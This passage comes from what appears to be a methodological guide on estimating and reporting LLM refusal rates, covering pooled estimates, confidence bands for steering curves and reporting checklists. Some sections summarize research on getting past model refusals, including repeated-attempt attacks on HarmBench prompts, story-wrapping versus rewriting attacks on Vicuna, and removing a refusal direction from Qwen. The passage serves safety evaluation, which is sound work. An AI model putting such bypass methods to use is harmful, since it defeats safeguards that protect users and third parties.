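This assumption can fail badly even in a careful comparison. Apart from the server problem, Mirzaei's models sometimes reached their length limit before giving a final answer. The largest model produced a readable answer with every method on only 109 of the 150 competition problems. Letting the model choose among eight solutions scored 2.4 points below repeated sampling with the same compute over all 150 problems, which was not a significant difference, but a significant 2.7 points above it over the 109. Mirzaei reports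 both results and treats a difference that appears in only one of them as suggestive.

The method also wastes data. If ten checkpoints each miss a different pool, they may have no pool in common.

### Estimating pool and checkpoint effects together

A model with pool and condition effects can use incomplete pools:

refusal rate = overall mean + pool effect + checkpoint effect + chance

The pool effect is how far a pool usually lies above or below the others, and the checkpoint effect is the change common to all pools. In the example, the checkpoint effect estimated from A and C is −5 points. The model therefore predicts 69 per cent for B and 71 per cent for D, which gives an estimated mean of 75 per cent over all four pools. The true figures for B and D were 68 and 72 per cent.

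With only two checkpoints, the statistical model gives the same estimated change as pools A and C alone. It is more useful with a longer series, because a pool missing at one checkpoint can still help to compare the others. It still needs overlap between the pools run at different checkpoints. If the first checkpoint had run only A and B and the later one only C and D, the means would be 78 and 77 per cent, and no calculation could separate the change between checkpoints from the difference between the pools.

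The formula assumes that every pool's refusal rate shifts by the same number of percentage points. This can push a prediction above 100 per cent, so statisticians often assume an equal shift in log-odds instead. Averaging the log-odds changes in A and C gives predictions of about 66 per cent for B and 69 for D, and an overall mean of 74 instead of 75. The results from A and C are not enough to tell which scale is right, so a conclusion that depends on the choice of scale has weak evidence behind it.

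### Partial pooling

The formula above treats the change as identical in every pool. A multilevel model relaxes this by letting each pool have its own change, on the assumption that the changes come from a common distribution. It then moves each pool's estimate part of the way towards the average, and moves it further when the pool has less data. This is called partial pooling. For a single refusal rate, the weight on the pool's own result is approximately

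weight = pool component ÷ (pool component + sampling variance)

For the invented pools, the weight is 24 ÷ (24 + 16) = 0.6. Pool C's rate of 88 per cent is 8 points above the mean, so its estimate becomes 80 + 0.6 × 8 = 84.8 per cent. If C had only 25 prompts, the weight would fall to 0.27 and the estimate to about 82 per cent. A pool with no results gets a weight of zero, so its estimate comes entirely from the other pools and has a wide interval. If the pool has results at another checkpoint, the statistical model can use those too.

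*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian framework and free software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models. These statistical models use each answer separately instead of averaging first, and they can represent repeats within prompts, prompts within topics and topics within larger domains. They also allow for groups with different amounts of data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend them even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider t-tests unreliable. But the analyst has to choose a prior (the starting range of plausible values) and check that the software's simulation has settled on a stable result.

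With only two pools, even with 20 answers in each, the prior largely determines the estimate of how much the change varies between pools. If the tester assumes a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin around the change of −5 is 4.2 points. If the tester assumes 6 points, the margin is 8.3. The observed changes of −4 and −6 favour the smaller standard deviation by less than two to one, so they barely help to choose between the two. A tester who gets a narrower interval than ± 12.7 this way should report the prior and show the result under a wider prior. Partial pooling also doesn't remove the bias when the lost results are missing not at random, unless the analyst models the cause of the loss.

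### Worst-case bounds

The tester can avoid making any assumptions about the missing pools by filling them in with the lowest and then the highest possible refusal rates. If the model had refused nothing in B and D at the later checkpoint, the mean would be (78 + 0 + 82 + 0) ÷ 4 = 40 per cent. If it had refused everything in them, the mean would be 90 per cent. These bounds ignore sampling error, so they cover only the mean refusal rate on these 400 prompts.

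A range of 40 to 90 per cent is too wide to be useful, since it allows either a large fall or a rise. Its width equals the missing share of the data, so the range is much more useful when little is missing. If five of 100 answers are lost and 78 of the other 95 are refusals, the rate on the full pool must be between 78 and 83 per cent. In Lyu and Rahmani's labelling results, the model matched the human raters on the topic of 147 of 187 prompts, and eight more prompts were lost to failures. Accuracy over all 195 must be between 75.4 and 79.5 per cent, and the researchers report the lower figure beside the usual 78.6, which leaves out the lost prompts.

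A mild assumption can narrow the bounds considerably. If the tester assumes that no pool changes by more than 15 points between these checkpoints, the range shrinks from 40–90 to 70–85 per cent. The tester can also calculate what would overturn the conclusion, so that readers can judge whether it is plausible. Here, the refusal rate on B and D would have had to rise by 5 points on average to cancel the fall seen in A and C.

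### Borrowing the spread from another model

A tester with one training run sometimes uses the spread between seeds measured on a smaller model, where extra runs take less compute, or in another condition. This assumes that the spread is the same in both cases, which the tester cannot check with a single run.

The evidence for that assumption is poor. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.9 points when SmolLM2 learned from a larger model's answers and 5.4 points when its training included examples of when to decline. These were the smallest and largest standard deviations among several recipes, and with three seeds each, even a sixfold difference falls just short of significance (p = 0.06). The true spreads may therefore be more alike than the measured ones, but three seeds are far too few to show that they are equal.

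Borrowing the spread across seeds from another model looks no safer. The same study measured how well each trained model kept the original model's pattern of refusals across questions, as a share of the best achievable correlation. After training on human-written answers, the results over three seeds ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.58 to 0.64 for SmolLM2, but from 0.11 to 0.69 for OLMo-2-1B. A researcher who had trained OLMo once and borrowed the spread from either of the others would have made the interval far too narrow. When a model has only one run per recipe, the study's rule is to report that and not borrow a spread.

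A spread borrowed from other runs may be unreliable even when they used the same model and recipe. SmolLM2 trained on human-written answers had a refusal rate of 28.4 per cent in one run on an Apple workstation, outside the range of 15.0 to 22.0 per cent from three seeds on an Nvidia processor. Fraser and colleagues found that repeated measurements generally varied more for a fine-tuned model than for its base model, so a spread borrowed from the base model would tend to be too small.

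The meaning of a spread in percentage points also depends on the refusal rate. On the log-odds scale, a spread of 5 points around a rate of 50 per cent corresponds to only about 1 point around 95 per cent. Anyone who borrows a spread should therefore convert it to log-odds first.

Borrowed figures are more useful for testing how fragile a result is. Suppose two training recipes, run once each, give refusal rates 5 points apart on a large set of prompts. The difference is significant only if the standard deviation between training seeds is below 5 ÷ (1.96 × √2), or about 1.8 points. Lyu and Rahmani's Gemma runs had standard deviations of 0.3 points on benign prompts and 0.2 on harmful ones, but four of the six SmolLM2 recipes with three seeds had standard deviations above 1.8 points.

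## Drawing and comparing refusal-rate curves

Most comparisons so far have involved two conditions, but a refusal-rate curve covers more. A tester may want to know the refusal rate at one setting, how steeply the curve rises, or where it passes some limit, and the uncertainty differs for each.

Suppose the tester writes four more invented pools, E to H, each with 100 benign prompts, and steers the model towards refusal at eight strengths. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the model refuses:

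| Strength | E | F | G | H | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 17 | 3 | 23 | 23.3 |
| 2.5 | 88 | 60 | 17 | 69 | 58.5 |
| 3.0 | 98 | 92 | 60 | 94 | 86.0 |
| 3.5 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 99 | 97.5 |
| 4.0 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99.8 |

### Why errors move together along a curve

Every point on pool E's curve uses the same 100 prompts. If E happens to contain many prompts that sound dangerous, its measured rate will be too high at several neighbouring strengths at once.

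Using the same prompts at each strength makes changes along the curve more certain than they would be with different prompts. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts at one strength and 60 at the next, and the 60 include all of the first 40. Each rate has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the two rates came from different prompts, the change of 20 points would have a standard error of 6.9 points, but the formula for paired prompts gives 4.0. The errors in the two rates have a correlation of 0.67. Points farther apart on the curve have nearly independent errors. The correlation between points at 10 and 90 per cent is only 0.11, again assuming that the prompts refused at the higher rate include all those refused at the lower one.

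### Resampling whole curves

A bootstrap for a curve resamples prompts, as it does for a single refusal rate, but keeps each sampled prompt's labels at all eight strengths together. The curve and any summary of it, such as its slope, are then recalculated from each sample. Drawing a separate sample of prompts at each strength would wrongly treat the points as independent and give the 20-point change a standard error of 6.9.

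For a claim about prompts from other teams, the program should draw whole pools, each with all its prompts and labels. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes a version with three levels. METR's program draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. Every time, it refits the curve and recalculates the weights that stop large families from dominating.

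METR has dozens of families to draw from, but with four pools a bootstrap can produce only 35 different combinations. Its standard errors are then typically about 13 per cent too small. The Atari results suggest that 20 or more pools would be enough. With fewer, it is better to calculate the summary for each pool and apply the t distribution to those values.

### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

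Testers usually show uncertainty as a shaded band around the curve. A pointwise band joins the separate 95% intervals at each point. If a curve has eight points and their estimates are independent, all eight intervals will contain the true rates only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time.

The simplest simultaneous band uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent error equally among the points. With eight points, each interval may miss 0.625 per cent of the time, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.73. The correction works whether or not the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances.

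When the errors move together, a Bonferroni band is wider than necessary. A sup-t band takes its multiplier from the resampled curves instead. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, give a procedure that carries over to refusal rates:

1. Resample whole prompts many times and recalculate every point of the curve.
2. Take the standard deviation of the resampled rates at each point as its standard error.
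3. For each resampled curve, find the point furthest from the original curve, measured in standard errors.
4. Use as the multiplier the distance that 95 per cent of these largest distances do not exceed.

Correlation between points reduces the problem with pointwise bands but does not remove it. Pohle and colleagues calculated that with ten points and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, 90% intervals would all contain their true values less than 60% of the time. A Bonferroni band would then be over 10% wider than a sup-t band. When the correlation is weak, the two bands are almost the same width. In an example with two outcomes, *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (2025) reports a sup-t multiplier of 2.23, compared with 2.24 for Bonferroni.

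*Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) tested both kinds of band on eight-point curves from simulated experiments that switch a treatment on and off. The individual intervals contained the true value close to 95 per cent of the time, but the pointwise band contained the whole true curve only 62 to 69 per cent of the time. Sup-t bands contained the whole curve 94 to 95 per cent of the time.

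The choice of band depends on the question:

| Question | What to use |
|---|---|
| What is the refusal rate at strength 2, which the tester picked in advance? | Pointwise interval |
| At which strengths does the model refuse fewer than 10 per cent of benign prompts? | Simultaneous band |
| At what strength does refusal cross 50 per cent? | An interval for the crossing itself |

Both bootstrap bands have zero width where the model refuses none or all of the prompts, as at strength 0.5. For a single pool, the tester can use the Wilson formula with z = 2.73 instead of 1.96. At zero refusals in 100, the upper limit rises from 3.7 to 7.0 per cent. At 50 refusals, the interval widens from 40–60 to 37–63 per cent.

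Some published bands show the range or standard deviation of the data rather than a confidence interval. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) plots the median of three training seeds and shades the area between the lowest and highest. With three seeds, that range contains the true median only 75% of the time at each point. Yamaguchi and colleagues plot how unpredictable a model's refusal decision remains as it writes out its reasoning. They shade one standard deviation either side of the mean across 32 prompts, which shows how much the prompts differ. A 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about a third as wide.

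### Three summaries of a curve

The change between the two ends of a curve is easy to explain, and its interval can be calculated with the formula for paired prompts or from the changes in several pools. But the change leaves out everything between the ends. In the invented example, refusal rises by 99 or 100 points in every pool, although it takes much more steering to reach the same rate for G than for E.

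A slope uses all the points. Refusal rates flatten out near 0 and 100 per cent, so statisticians usually fit a straight line to the log-odds:

log-odds of refusal = a + b × strength

The slope b is about 4 in each invented pool, so raising the strength by 0.5 multiplies the odds of refusal by e², or about 7. The fit should use refusal counts, because the log-odds are infinite at rates of 0 and 100 per cent. Standard software treats every answer as independent, so the interval for b should come from resampling whole prompts or from the slopes of several pools.

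The crossing point is the strength at which the model refuses half the prompts. On the fitted line it is −a ÷ b. METR uses the same idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which fits a curve to a model's successes on tasks that take people different lengths of time and defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In the invented pools, refusal crosses 50 per cent at strengths of 2.0, 2.4, 2.9 and 2.3. The mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the 95% interval is

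2.4 ± 3.18 × 0.37 ÷ √4 = 1.8 to 3.0

This interval applies to pools from other teams. The interval for more prompts from the same four sources is much narrower. The error in a crossing is roughly the error in the curve's height divided by the curve's slope. Near its crossing, each pool's curve has a standard error of 5 points and rises by about 100 points per unit of strength, so the crossing has a standard error of about 0.05. The average of four such crossings has a margin of 0.05 either side.

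An error in a curve's height moves its 50 per cent crossing much further when the curve is flat than when it is steep. Some resampled curves may never reach 50 per cent or may slope the wrong way. Dropping those curves without comment would make the interval for the crossing look too narrow. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, resampled the task families 1,000 times and checked each fit. If more than 5 per cent of the fits failed, the study marked the interval and left it out of its counts.

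The 50 per cent crossing also depends on the shape assumed for the fitted curve, because points far from the crossing affect where the curve reaches 50 per cent. Testing more strengths near the crossing reduces this dependence. If refusal rises and then falls, the curve may cross 50 per cent more than once, and a single crossing would be a poor summary.

### Why the averaged curve is flatter

The mean refusal rate over the four pools rises by at most 35 points between neighbouring strengths. The largest rise is 38 points in E, 43 in both F and G, and 46 in H. The averaged curve is flatter than all four pool curves because the pools' refusal rates rise at different strengths. At strength 2.5, for example, E's rate is close to its maximum while G's has barely risen.

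The log-odds slope of the averaged curve is about 3 between strengths 2 and 2.5, compared with 4 in each pool. The averaged curve correctly shows what share of all 400 prompts the model refuses at a given strength. To describe how sharply refusal rises with strength within a typical pool, the tester needs to calculate the slope in each pool and average the four results.

Averaging the curves affects high thresholds more than the midpoint. The averaged curve crosses 50 per cent at about 2.4, the same as the mean of the pools' separate crossings. It reaches 90 per cent at 3.1, while the pools reach it at 2.9 on average.

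The online analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that this kind of variation leads METR to overstate its 80 per cent horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time, by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. The size of the error depends on what METR's curve represents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats the target as the average success rate over all tasks of a given length, which would already include the unusually hard ones. A researcher who publishes a crossing should therefore say whether it describes a typical task or the average over tasks.

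A single pool's curve is also an average over its prompts, so it can rise smoothly even if the model switches abruptly from answering to refusing each prompt, as long as the switches happen at different strengths. To find out whether the switches are abrupt, the tester has to ask each prompt several times at every strength. If they are, almost every prompt will get either all refusals or none at any given strength.

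### At least one answer in K requests

Averaging has a larger effect on another curve, which shows the share of prompts that get at least one non-refusal when a user sends the same request K times in new conversations. (K stood for the number of pools in the planning formula.) If the model fails to refuse a prompt with probability p each time, independently, the chance of at least one non-refusal is

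1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Consider two invented models that both refuse 99 per cent of the time on average. The first has a 1 per cent chance of answering any prompt. The second has a 2 per cent chance of answering half the prompts and never answers the rest:

| Requests per prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

Models with the same average refusal rate can therefore have different curves. If a third model always answered one prompt in 100 and never answered the others, its curve would stay at 1 per cent however often the user asked. For a given average, the curve is highest when every prompt has the same chance of being answered, so putting the average rate into the formula gives an upper limit.

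Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in real data from repeated attempts to get past several models' refusals on 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. For most models, the average of this chance over prompts fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because a small group of prompts with very low chances of success accounted for most of the remaining failures. On Llama 3 8B, the attack eventually succeeded on every prompt, so no such group remained and the average fell faster than a power law.

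With R answers to a prompt, r of them refusals, a tester can estimate the curve for any K up to R without assuming anything about how the chances vary between prompts. For each prompt, the estimate is the chance that K answers drawn from the R include at least one non-refusal:

1 − [r × (r − 1) × … × (r − K + 1)] ÷ [R × (R − 1) × … × (R − K + 1)]

Suppose a model refuses in 18 of 20 answers to a prompt. If a tester draws K = 5 of those answers at random without replacement, the chance that at least one is not a refusal is 45 per cent. To plot this chance against K, the tester averages it over all prompts at each K and resamples whole prompts to get an uncertainty band. The points on the curve are strongly correlated because they are all calculated from the same answers.

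Extending the curve beyond R is much riskier. After 100 refusals in a row, the chance of an answer may still be as high as about 3 per cent, so the chance of at least one answer in 90 new requests is between zero and 94 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a distribution to the prompts' chances of an answer, including those too small to measure. On simulated data, their estimate of how fast the average improves had about a tenth of the error of an estimate from fitting a line to the curve, and the method still worked well when the assumed distribution was wrong. For real prompts, the result still depends on an assumption about unobserved chances.

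Judging errors also build up over repeated requests. If a judge has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking each refusal for an answer, about 60 per cent of the prompts that a model always refuses will appear to get an answer within 90 requests. This may help explain why, when Nguyen and colleagues repeated their 50 requests, phrase matching counted all of them as successful, the classifier 80 per cent and the rubric judge half. People should therefore check the answers that determine the curve, especially when a prompt has only one apparent non-refusal.

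### A published set of steering curves

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* plots refusal and over-refusal curves for Gemma-2-9B under 11 steering patterns, each taken from a different kind of refusal, at strengths of 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100. Every point on the refusal curves uses the same 100 harmful prompts, and every point on the over-refusal curves uses the same 100 benign prompts. The plot shows no uncertainty intervals. If the prompts were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for rates near 50 per cent and 4 percentage points for rates near 95 per cent.

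All the curves start at 50 per cent because the researchers chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of them. At strength 10, the refusal rate on harmful prompts is 89 to 97 per cent, but over-refusal is only 20 to 29 per cent. Steering towards refusal therefore seems at first to make the model refuse fewer benign prompts.

How the researchers chose the prompts may explain part of this. The model may usually answer a benign prompt that it refused once, so a new run would give a lower refusal rate even without steering. On a test set of the same design, an unsteered run of Llama refused 44 per cent of the harmful prompts and 26 per cent of the benign ones, not 50 per cent of each. The curve should start from new answers rather than those the researchers used to choose the prompts.

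Yamaguchi and colleagues also chose prompts in a way that largely fixed both ends of their curve, so only the path between them is informative. The decision on these prompts was very uncertain before the model began reasoning and nearly settled once it finished. One model's uncertainty fell sharply after the first few sentences, and another's fell gradually.

If we interpolate between the published rates on the log-odds scale, over-refusal crosses 50 per cent at strengths of about 17 to 26 for the seven patterns related to safety and content rules, and at about 39 to 62 for the four related to unclear or impossible requests.

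The highest of these crossings is also the least certain, because its curve is nearly flat. Over-refusal for the pattern from incomplete requests rises only from 38 to 47 per cent between strengths 30 and 60, so moving the whole curve up or down by 10 percentage points would put the crossing anywhere from strength 37 to 72. For the steeper curve of a general safety pattern, the same shift would put it between 19 and 31. The two groups still differ clearly at strength 30, where over-refusal is 38 to 40 per cent in the group that includes the incomplete-request pattern and 56 to 82 per cent in the other.

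Two of the paper's tables give results for the incomplete-request pattern at strength 100, which allows a rough check on how repeatable the plotted points are. One table has refusal rates of 92 per cent on harmful prompts and 94 per cent on benign ones, and the other has 98 and 88 per cent. The harm gap is −2 percentage points in the first table and +10 in the second.

The researchers also rebuilt the patterns from up to 128 prompts instead of 32, and no rate changed by more than 4 percentage points. But they tested this at strength 100, where nearly all the rates were close to 100 per cent and had little room to change. Repeating the comparison at strength 30 would be a stronger test.

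### Comparing two curves

Suppose the tester tries a second steering pattern on pools E to H, and refusal crosses 50 per cent at strengths of 2.4, 2.9, 3.5 and 2.8. The mean is 2.9, with an interval from 2.2 to 3.6. This overlaps the first pattern's interval of 1.8 to 3.0, but overlapping intervals do not show that two results agree. The second pattern crosses 50 per cent at a higher strength than the first in every pool, by 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The mean difference is 0.5 ± 0.13, so the second pattern clearly needs more strength to reach 50 per cent refusal.

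To compare entire curves, the tester can subtract one from the other at every strength and put a simultaneous confidence band around the difference. The curves differ at the strengths where the band excludes zero. When resampling, the tester has to keep each prompt's labels under both patterns together. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) recommends sup-t bands of this kind for comparing two methods of ranking chemical compounds.

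A given value on the horizontal axis has to mean the same thing for both curves. In the published steering study, the strongest setting was 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, because the models' internal activity differs in scale. Comparing crossings between these models would be meaningless. A tester can instead compare their refusal rates on harmful prompts at settings where their over-refusal rates are equal.

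Curves can also cross, so a comparison at one setting can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods of getting past the refusals of the model Vicuna. Rewriting the request succeeded on 64 per cent of requests with up to 25 answers each, while wrapping it in a story succeeded on 32 per cent with one answer each. When the researchers allowed both methods up to five answers per request, the story method succeeded on 66 per cent and rewriting on 16 per cent. They had also cut the number of starting points for rewriting from five to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

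### Choosing the best point after looking

Testers often pick the best setting on a curve and report its measured rate. This overstates the result, because chance partly determines which setting looks best. Suppose the true refusal rate on harmful prompts is 80 per cent at all eight settings, and each setting is tested on its own 100 prompts. The highest of the eight measured rates will average almost 86 per cent. If the settings share prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement falls from almost 6 percentage points to about 3.

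Results also vary with the seed. In another experiment in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the researchers used five different seeds to build a refusal pattern, which they then removed from Qwen-7B. On average, the model stopped refusing 35.0 per cent of the harmful prompts, but the figure ranged from 16.8 per cent with the worst seed to 63.8 per cent with the best. The paper gives both the mean and the best result, but only the mean is a guide to what another researcher should expect from a new seed.

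The safest method is to choose the setting on some prompts and measure its rate on others. The steering study used a separate set of prompts to choose its steering strengths. If the tester has no prompts to spare, a simultaneous band still gives a valid interval for the chosen point, because it covers all the points at once, but the estimate itself will still tend to be too high.

Trying more settings also gives a method more chances to look good. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) addresses this with tuning curves, which plot the best result against the number of settings tried, and provides simultaneous confidence bands for them. If a tester has tried five settings for one steering method and 50 for another, they should compare the methods' best results after five settings each.

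### Marking points with fewer pools

If pool G had no results at strength 2.5, the mean at that strength would be 72 per cent, based on the other three pools, instead of 58.5 per cent for all four. The averaged curve would then seem to cross 50 per cent at 2.3 instead of 2.4. A reader who saw only the line would have no reason to suspect that results were missing.

The main line should therefore use only the pools that ran at every strength, or estimates from a statistical model with pool effects. The tester can add the incomplete averages as hollow markers not connected to the line, and print the number of pools and prompts under each strength. Thin lines for the individual pools also show the gaps, and how much of the averaged curve's gentle slope comes from averaging. The uncertainty band must widen where pools are missing. With only two pools, the band may be too wide to draw, and it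 is more informative to plot the two results as separate points.

Even when every run is complete, a curve can also extend past the range where the test is informative. The plot in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A repeated-request curve needs a similar mark at the largest number of requests sent, and any extension beyond that point should be dashed.

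## Reporting the result so that others can check it

A researcher who doubts a refusal rate can recalculate it from the saved labels, rerun the same prompts, or measure it with new prompts. Each check tests something different and requires different information from the original tester.

### Three ways to check a result

Another researcher can check the result most quickly by rerunning the original analysis code on the original labels, which should give exactly the same figures. The tester therefore has to publish the code and a file with one row for every planned answer, giving the prompt's identifier, pool, condition, seeds and label. To reproduce a bootstrap interval, the researcher also needs the random seed for the resampling. The software described in *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses 1,000 resamples and a seed of zero by default.

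Recalculating refusal rates from the labels exposes mistakes in counting. For example, *RefusalBench* gives two slightly different ranges for its models' refusal rates, and a reader could use the labels to find out which answers each range includes. But a reader can't detect a biased judge this way, because the judge's mistakes are already in the labels.

Running the same prompts again, on another computer or through another provider, shows whether the result depends on the original set-up. Anyone repeating the run needs the exact prompts, model version, settings and judge. Some labels will change between runs, so the new refusal rate will seldom match the original exactly. In the invented pool with 16 borderline prompts, the refusal rate had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from run to run. About 95 per cent of pairs of runs should therefore differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 2,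 or 5.5 points. A larger difference suggests that the model, the software or the judge has changed.

Measuring with new prompts tests the claim about prompts in general. Another team can do this without seeing the old prompts, but it needs their specification: the harms to cover, the share of prompts for each, the writers' instructions and the grounds for rejecting a prompt. Results can also differ much more than with the old prompts. With the invented variance components, two separately written pools of 100 prompts can give refusal rates up to 17.5 points apart for the same model. Anyone who writes that a result "replicated" should therefore say which check it passed.

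### What to report

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The population of prompts that the claim covers | It determines which margin of error is right |
| The source of the prompts, a hash of each, and the number in each harm category | Others can confirm that they have the same prompts and recalculate the rate for another mix of harms |
| The numbers of pools, prompts and answers | Five answers to one prompt are weaker evidence than one answer to each of five prompts |
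| The generation, pool and training seeds, each under its own name | "Seed 42" could mean any of them |
| Temperature, system prompt, length limit, safety filters, software and batch settings | Each can change the labels while the model and prompts stay the same |
| The model's version, its provider and the date of the run | A provider can change a model without changing its name |
| The judge's version, instructions, temperature and accuracy on human-labelled answers | Another judge can give a very different rate for the same answers |
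| Refusals and total answers for each pool and condition | Readers can calculate other averages and intervals |
| The interval method and the unit it resamples | Resampling answers, prompts or pools gives intervals of different widths |
| Planned, completed and failed runs, with the reason for each failure | The lost runs may have had unusually high or low refusal rates |
| Choices made after seeing the results | The best of several settings usually looks better than it is |

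The list is long, but a testing program can record most of it automatically. People have to write down the population, the reasons for failures and the later choices, and these are easy to forget once the study is over.

When runs fail, *Cortex* requires researchers to leave out any combination of settings with missing runs and list it with the reason, so that an average over the seeds that finished is not mistaken for a complete result. For prompt pools, researchers can follow a milder rule and report the results of the pools that ran without giving an overall average.

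### A model table and statement

In the earlier example with two training checkpoints, the tester had no results from pools B and D at the later one. If a server failure was the cause, the results table could look like this:

| Checkpoint | Pool A | Pool B | Pool C | Pool D | Mean of all four pools (95% interval) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82/100 | 74/100 | 88/100 | 76/100 | 80% (70 to 90%) | 4 of 4 pools |
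| Later | 78/100 | not run | 82/100 | not run | not calculated | 2 of 4 pools |

A note under the table should explain that the interval treats each pool as one observation and uses the t distribution, and that the server failure caused both gaps. The tester could then summarise the result in three sentences:

> At the first checkpoint, the model refused 320 of 400 harmful prompts. Its estimated average refusal rate over many pools written to the same specification is 80 per cent (95% interval 70 to 90 per cent). Only pools A and C have results at both checkpoints. Refusal on those two pools fell from 85 to 80 per cent, but two pools are too few to show that refusal fell on such pools in general (95% interval for the change −18 to +8 points). These intervals do not account for differences between training runs or mistakes that the judge makes in every pool.

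Many papers would shorten the first result to "80 per cent (n = 400)". The usual binomial formula then gives an interval of 76 to 84 per cent, which is right only for more prompts from the same four sources. The short form omits the 14-point gap between pools B and C. It could also describe 80 prompts asked five times each, for which the standard error would be 4 points instead of 2 with the invented variance components.

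The short form is even more misleading in a comparison. The later checkpoint's entry would be "80 per cent (n = 200)", which hides both the fall in refusal and which pools are missing.

### How official guidance compares

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. The draft was open for comment until 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

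Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of the draft's reporting practices. NIST names two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items. These correspond to within-prompt and between-prompt variance, so a tester with several prompt pools has to add the pool component. NIST also warns that conditions such as prompt format can cause variation that the analysis misses. It suggests reporting results for each item as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

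The Princeton researchers run each task five times and recommend that testers also report how much each task's outcome varies between runs. Without this, a model that always fails the same tasks looks the same as one that fails different tasks every time, although the first is easier to fix. The same is true of refusals. But repeats do little to narrow the interval around the refusal rate for harmful prompts in general, so testers who only want that rate should not have to do five runs.

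NIST's *AITE Test Results*, from a programme that tests models on hidden data, has simpler tables than the one above. Their columns list the model, the submission date, the test set version and the score with its 95% interval. A refusal table also needs the counts and the coverage.

Researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, must complete a checklist, and *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes a completed copy. Under the guidelines for its item on statistical significance, researchers should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a rate below zero.

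The checklist's weakness is that researchers can answer "yes" without covering the largest source of variation. Yu and colleagues answered "yes" and explained that each row of their main tables comes from a single training run, though they also report results from three training seeds for one of their three models. Readers would learn very little from the "yes" without this honest explanation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten member governments and institutions include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published its *Best Practice* guidance in July 2026. *Best Practice* doesn't cover the interpretation of results or refusal testing, which it classes with attempts to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but much of its advice on record-keeping still applies. It advises testers to keep the full logs of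 both the model and the judge, record the exact version of the code, and mark whether each log comes from a debugging, development or final run. The Network also considers it best practice to preregister a test, which means writing and approving the plan and a draft of the results report before starting work on the model.

Some of the Network's guidance would spoil a refusal test. To find out the most a model can do, the Network suggests adjusting prompts over successive runs, for example to reduce refusals, but in a refusal test this would change the quantity being measured. The Network also suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for such adjustments and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result, which would leave 80 to 120 prompts out of 400. A tester who needs to adjust only the judge's instructions can use a small separate set of answers and keep all 400 prompts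 for the result.

The AAIMES Network post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and disclosing any relationship with the model's developer. It cites refusal counting as a task in which a language-model judge can skew results, and recommends that people check some of the answers.

However, the post explains the intervals incorrectly. For a score of 83 out of 100, it gives a 95% interval of 74 to 89 per cent and calls this the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. The interval estimates the true rate, and a score from a new set would fall outside it much more often than 5 per cent of the time.

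### What error bars in recent papers cover

Yu and colleagues train a model to resist attacks from a second model that learns alongside it. Their error bars cover the training seed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table compares the spread over three seeds with the effect of giving the first seed's answers to other judges:

| Measure | Three seeds, judged by Qwen3Guard | First seed, Qwen3Guard | First seed, WildGuard | First seed, GPT-4o |
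|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on 200 unsafe XSTest prompts | 87.5 to 89.0% | 88.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers to 2,000 disguised prompts | 6.2 to 7.6% | 6.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

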